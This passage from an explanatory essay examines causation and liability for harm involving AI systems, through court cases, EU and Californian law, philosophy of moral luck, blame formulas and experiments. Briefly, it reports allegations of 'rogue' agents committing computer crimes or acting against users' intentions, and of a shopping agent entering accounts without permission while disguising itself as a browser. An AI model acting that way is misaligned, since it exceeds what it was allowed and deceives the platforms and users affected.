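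However, the decision should not count as exogenous noise, because the families allege that the chatbot influenced it. Holding the decision fixed in the counterfactual would assume that the chatbot had no influence on it, which is the point in dispute.

### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury made findings about an automated system. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

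Tesla blamed McGee alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly and encouraged them to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

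Data from the car became central to the trial. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent it to Tesla soon after the crash. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle but failed to prevent the crash. Without the data, the jury would have had to rely much more on McGee's memory and Tesla's account of its own system.

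In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, and assessed compensation at $129 million. Florida defendants generally pay only their own share, so Tesla's part was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish conduct rather than measure the harm it caused. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

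The jury first had to find that Tesla's conduct was a legal cause of the harm. It then divided the fault by judgment, not with a formula such as the Shapley value. The 33% is Tesla's share of that fault, not a probability of necessity (PN). If a watchful driver and a better-designed Autopilot would each have prevented the crash, PN is 1 for both McGee and Tesla.

This crash was easier to analyse than the chatbot deaths because the competing causes acted within seconds of each other and the car recorded many of them. The driver was inattentive but did not want to crash, whereas a chatbot allegedly affects whether someone wants to die. A jury could still divide fault in a chatbot case, but it would have less evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot.

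### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, changes who bears the uncertainty about causation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. If a country is late, a claimant can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

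The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

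The other is a set of presumptions about causation. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is "typically consistent" with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

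The cold store's owner could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property used exclusively for business. A family whose freezer was controlled by the same agent, with the same loss rates, could claim. If they established that the agent's cooling was defective, the court would presume that the defect had caused the loss, because spoiled food is typical of that defect. The manufacturer could rebut this with a record of a power dip, since PN on dip nights was only 0.06. Without a record, it would probably pay for losses that would have happened anyway, so the presumption gives it a reason to install the meter.

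The directive's rules on sharing fault also differ from Florida's. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. A court may still reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI's misuse argument would remain available in a case like Raine's.

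A suicide linked to a chatbot would test the directive's limits. The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. However, its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) state that information is not a product, and a company could argue that a chatbot's replies are information. The family could answer that the defect is in the software that produces the replies. The family would then have to persuade a court that suicide is a typical result of that defect, or that a causal link is likely despite the other causes.

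The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. That second link is the harder one to prove in the chatbot cases, so the proposal would have given these families limited help.

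### Logs and their deadlines

Disclosure works only if someone kept the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and allow the provider and the company using the system to monitor it. Both must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Product Liability Directive will therefore apply for about a year before the first of these logging duties takes effect.

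Six months is also much shorter than the three years the directive gives claimants to sue, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could lawfully delete a log long before a claim arrives unless another rule requires it to keep the data. The logging duties would not cover every AI agent either. A cold store's cooling system is probably not high-risk under the Act, nor is a general-purpose chatbot simply because people discuss their problems with it.

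Even a log that complies with the Act may not allow a faithful replay, since the Act does not specifically require companies to save the random draws behind a model's words. According to the Product Liability Directive's recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging can be presumed defective. The claimant would then not have to prove a defect, but might still have to prove that the defect caused the damage.

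### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, found that the customer had reasonably relied on the answer, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

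AB 316 leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the cold store example, a vendor could not escape liability by saying that the agent had chosen the settings itself, but it could still try to show that the standard controller would have lost the stock too, or that a worker had left the door open. It is less certain whether the vendor could blame an unlucky random draw. A court could reasonably treat the argument that nobody had chosen the poor settings as the forbidden defence in different words.

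### When agents buy, sell or break in

Some lawsuits now involve AI agents that act rather than only converse. In their October 2026 complaints against OpenAI, states raise concerns about "rogue" agents committing computer crimes or acting against their users' intentions. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These admissions may make it easier to establish what happened, but a court would still have to decide what harm followed and whether OpenAI is legally responsible for it.

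Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon alleges that the agent entered customers' accounts on its site without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. The dispute is mainly about access rather than whether the agent caused a bad purchase.

In 2017, a fault at Quoine's currency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell one digital currency for another at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract by doing so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew, because the program did what he had written. They limited that reasoning to programs that always produce the same output from the same input. The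 reasoning is much harder to apply to an agent that chooses its trades by random draw, since its developer may not have anticipated the trade.

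## Should accountability follow the outcome or the risk taken?

Suppose two companies, one in Lyon and one in Lille, store food for other people and run identical copies of the agent. On the same evening, both copies choose settings that can handle heat loads up to 95. The load reaches 97 in Lyon, where the night is hotter, and 80 in Lille, so only the Lyon stock spoils. The standard controller can handle a load of 97, so the agent caused the loss. But both companies took the same risk and neither controlled the weather, so it is unclear whether the Lyon company deserves a heavier penalty.

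### Moral luck

The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for this kind of problem in 1976. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and dies, the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, although his negligence is the same. Nagel finds it irrational to judge people for what they can't control. But temperament and circumstances are also partly luck, so applying that principle consistently would leave almost nothing to judge. He thinks the problem has no satisfactory solution.

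Williams was more willing to give luck a role. He used the term "agent-regret" for what a driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own, as distinct from a bystander's sorrow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he argued that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the highest kind of value.

The case for judging the two companies alike is that they made the same choice with the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes David Enoch's example of a basketball coach picking a player for the last shot. We can assess the coach's choice without knowing whether the ball went in, and that assessment is a better guide to the coach's future decisions than the result. Michael Zimmerman argues that someone can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. On his view,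 the Lyon company is responsible for a spoiled batch and the Lille company isn't, but they deserve equal blame. This argument is stronger for AI agents than for drivers because engineers can check that two copies of a program are identical, while nobody can check that two drivers were equally careless.

There is also a good reason to treat the companies differently. The Lyon customers have lost their stock, and it is fairer for the company that took the risk to bear the cost than for customers who did nothing. This is a reason for the Lyon company to compensate them, but not a reason to think worse of the company.

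A bad outcome can also be evidence of a hidden fault. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, points out that we rarely know how careless someone was, so we reasonably become suspicious when damage occurs. For an inspector who doesn't know the agent's loss rate, the Lyon loss is evidence that the rate is high. But both companies use the same software, so the loss is equally strong evidence against the Lille company. Wolf imagines a second negligent driver who reads about the fatal accident in the newspaper and immediately has his own brakes fixed. The Lille company should react the same way to the Lyon loss.

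Wolf accepts that the drivers are equally blameworthy, but treats them differently because she considers it a virtue to accept the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice demands. She thinks we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child felt no worse than the other. In her view, his friends should console him, but he should feel bad enough to need it. Critics reply that if he ought to blame himself more, there is little reason to deny that he is more blameworthy.

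However, strong guilt about an outcome is poor evidence of having caused it. Wolf supposes that the neglected brakes made an accident 10% more likely. If that means 1.1 times as likely, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, so the child would probably have died even if the driver had checked his brakes. A company can't feel guilt, but its managers can still take responsibility by apologising, paying compensation promptly and fixing the agent before a court orders them to.

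### A score for the choice itself

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a score that ignores how things turned out. They compare the chosen action a with each alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(outcome under a) − P(outcome under a′))

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the cost of an action to the person taking it, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N gives cost less weight. The formula includes cost because we don't usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives to save someone else. The final score is the highest score across all the alternatives.

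If the standard controller is the only alternative and costs the same to run, the score is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 in both Lyon and Lille every night, whether or not the stock spoils. The attributable fraction of 0.60 applies only after a loss. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the score accounts for cost.

Suppose the standard controller costs €50 a night more than the agent, and a skilled person, who would lose stock on 1% of nights, costs €150 a night more.

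| Alternative | Added risk | Score if N = 200 | Score if N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Skilled person | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

N therefore affects which baseline determines the score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. If a spoiled batch is worth €100,000, using the skilled person instead of the agent would cost the company €150 and prevent €4,000 of expected losses a night. Excusing the company because of that €150 would be far too lenient. Anyone using the formula should choose N with the size of the harm in mind.

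Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the score to use the probabilities the company should have had, as with the forecast the agent never opened, so a company that never tested its agent could not defend itself by saying it had expected a 2% loss rate.

The score works less well for groups. If many fishermen each expect the others to overfish, each can reasonably think his own catch will make little difference, so each gets a low score while the fish stocks collapse. Trading agents that all sell during a crash could escape blame in the same way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the group as if it were one agent, but leave open how to divide that score among its members.

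### Beckers's definition of responsibility

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) makes responsibility depend partly on the outcome. An agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome, under Beckers's counterfactual version of the NESS test, and if it believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to be its cause. Beckers counts any action that results from a program's correct operation as under the AI system's control, which would include an unlucky random draw.

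Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about cases where the outcome is certain anyway. If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, no one raises the probability of death, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition everyone's blameworthiness is 0. Beckers finds that unacceptable. Under his definition, each marksman is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows a power cut is coming and switches off the cooling at the moment the power fails is responsible for the loss.

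Reducing the probability of the outcome must come before avoiding being a cause of it. In Beckers's example, a man can turn on a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode. If he leaves it off, the bomb will explode with probability 0.6, depending on what someone else does. Because of the wiring, he has a 0.4 chance of being a cause of the explosion if he turns his switch on and a 0.6 chance if he leaves it off. Someone who cared only about not being a cause would therefore turn it on. Similarly, an AI agent trained only to avoid causing losses could learn to make them more likely.

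Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight someone has to choose. In the simple model of the cold store, both increases are 0.03, so the Lyon agent scores 0.03 × (1 + α). The Lille agent scores 0 because it caused no loss. Whether an agent is responsible at all therefore depends on luck, while its degree of responsibility depends on the risk it took. Beckers treats blame separately, and says that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is not responsible for the death but still acted in a blameworthy way.

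The definition also requires the agent's own probabilities, which investigators can't read directly from a language model. They could use loss rates from tests instead, but they would then be judging the agent by what it should have believed.

### Paying for losses or paying for risk

The law can change what companies find worth doing. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Claimants usually still have to prove causation, but in the simplified version here, the operator (the company running the agent) pays for every batch that spoils. Under a charge for added risk, the operator pays (p1 − p0) times the value of the stock every night, whether or not anything spoils. The table shows the expected cost per night for stock worth €100,000.

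| Who controls the cooling | Loss rate | Strict liability | Charge for added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5% | €5,000 | €3,000 |
| Standard controller | 2% | €2,000 | €0 |
| Skilled person | 1% | €1,000 | €0 |

Replacing the agent with the standard controller saves the operator €3,000 a night under either rule, which equals the expected losses prevented. An operator that can always pay therefore has the same incentive to switch under both rules, and also under proportional liability, which costs €3,000 a night on average.

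The two rules reward other improvements differently. Under strict liability, hiring the skilled person saves the operator a further €1,000 a night, but the charge doesn't reward doing better than the baseline. New door seals that cut the loss rate by one percentage point under every controller would also save the operator €1,000 a night under strict liability but nothing under the charge, because the gap between 4% and 1% is still three points. But strict liability makes the operator pay for losses in heatwaves that would have defeated the standard controller too, which may discourage it from storing food at all.

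Under strict liability, the authorities have to measure much less. A court only needs to know that the stock spoiled while the agent was in charge, and the operator has good reason to measure the risk for itself. To set the charge, a regulator has to estimate p1 and p0, which takes hundreds of nights under each controller. If it estimates p1 at 4% when the true value is 5%, it undercharges the operator by €1,000 every night. The operator could also submit a carefully tuned version for testing and then run a cheaper one.

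The charge works better than strict liability when the operator can't pay for a loss in full. If the operator has only €40,000, strict liability costs it at most that much per loss, or an average of €2,000 a night with the agent and €800 with the standard controller. Switching to the standard controller would reduce its liability by only €1,200 a night, so it will keep an agent that cuts its running costs by €2,000 even though that agent adds €3,000 of expected losses. Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It is most serious for AI systems that could do more damage than their operators could pay for.

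A charge of €3,000 a night avoids the problem because the operator pays before anything goes wrong. But the charge does not compensate the Lyon customers unless the money goes into a fund. Over 100 nights, the fund would collect €300,000 from each operator, against expected losses of €500,000. The fund would cover the losses the agent added but not those that would have happened anyway.

Compulsory insurance combines features of both rules. The insurer pays the customers after a loss, and the operator pays a regular premium. The premium gives the operator a reason to improve only if it falls with the risk, so the insurer, rather than the regulator, has to measure the risk.

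### When the outcome should change the penalty

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström proved a result that helps decide when a penalty should depend on the outcome. It concerns someone who dislikes financial risk and whose choices others can't fully observe. The best contract uses an extra piece of information only if it reveals something about the choice that the other information does not. If S is everything else on record, the penalty can ignore the outcome when:

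P(outcome | choice, S) = P(outcome | S)

Suppose a regulator can see the settings that both agents chose. Given those settings, spoilage depends only on the heat load, so the regulator learns nothing more about the choice from whether the stock spoiled. A heavier penalty for the Lyon company would then expose companies to extra financial risk without improving their incentives.

If the regulator can't see the settings or even which controller was running, the outcome is useful evidence. A loss is 2.5 times as likely under the agent as under the standard controller, so the penalty should depend on whether a loss occurred. It should also depend on the circumstances of the loss. In the earlier example with power dips, a loss is 3.6 times as likely under the agent on an ordinary night, but only 1.06 times as likely on a night with a dip, so a loss on a night with a dip should affect the penalty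 much less. Losses at nearby stores would also be informative, because if every store in Lyon lost its stock, the heat was probably the cause.

Holmström's result is about incentives, so it doesn't settle whether to compensate the customers. It also matters less when a company is large enough to bear extra risk with little harm. Someone can know an agent's settings without knowing how dangerous they are. A real loss may reveal a weakness that no test covered, and regulators should then investigate every copy of the agent, including the one in Lille.

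### How people judge

People often judge a decision partly by its outcome, a tendency called outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, and gave them all the information the decision-maker had. The students still rated the same decision as better when it turned out well.

Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, suggest a way to reduce it. People who saw only one version of a story blamed the person more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they inferred that the person had been more negligent. People who compared both versions tended to blame the two people equally. A court considering the Lyon loss might therefore judge the company's choice more fairly if it also heard about Lille.

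A 2008 study by Fiery Cushman, cited by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person believed and intended. When they decide on punishment, they also consider what the person caused.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people divide blame between a person and an AI system. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated each from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and in the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method.

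| Who made the choices | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the illegal method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to their causal ratings. But they held people to a stricter standard than AIs. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of person and AI, a person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders got an average blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI obeying a person. A person who chose to hack accounts after an AI had asked only for money got 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same.

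Another experiment included a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored the results. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. Describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, also reduced the user's causal rating, from 51 to 25 in the version where the user asked only for money. The user had done the same thing in both descriptions, so a company's lawyers could shift blame by changing how they describe its product. But these experiments can't show how much luck matters, because the hacking succeeded in every version.

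Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, came closer to testing the effect of luck. They showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The AI knew about traffic jams and the person knew about road closures. Partway through, the person decided which of them would drive the rest of the way.

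The journeys came in pairs that looked identical except for one traffic jam, which the person in the car didn't know about. The jam determined whether the opposite decision would have got them there on time. Participants rated the person about 6.5 points more responsible on average when the other choice would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so there may have been no effect.

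A model based on what else the person could have done, and how likely they were to do it, predicted the average ratings of the person well, with a correlation of 0.83. For the AI, a similar counterfactual model reached only 0.64, while a model based only on how long the AI had driven reached 0.96. Ratings of the AI varied little between journeys, so this is weak evidence of a general rule. But if jurors think this way, they may hold the cold store's agent responsible for every loss, including the two in five that would have happened anyway, because it was always in charge.
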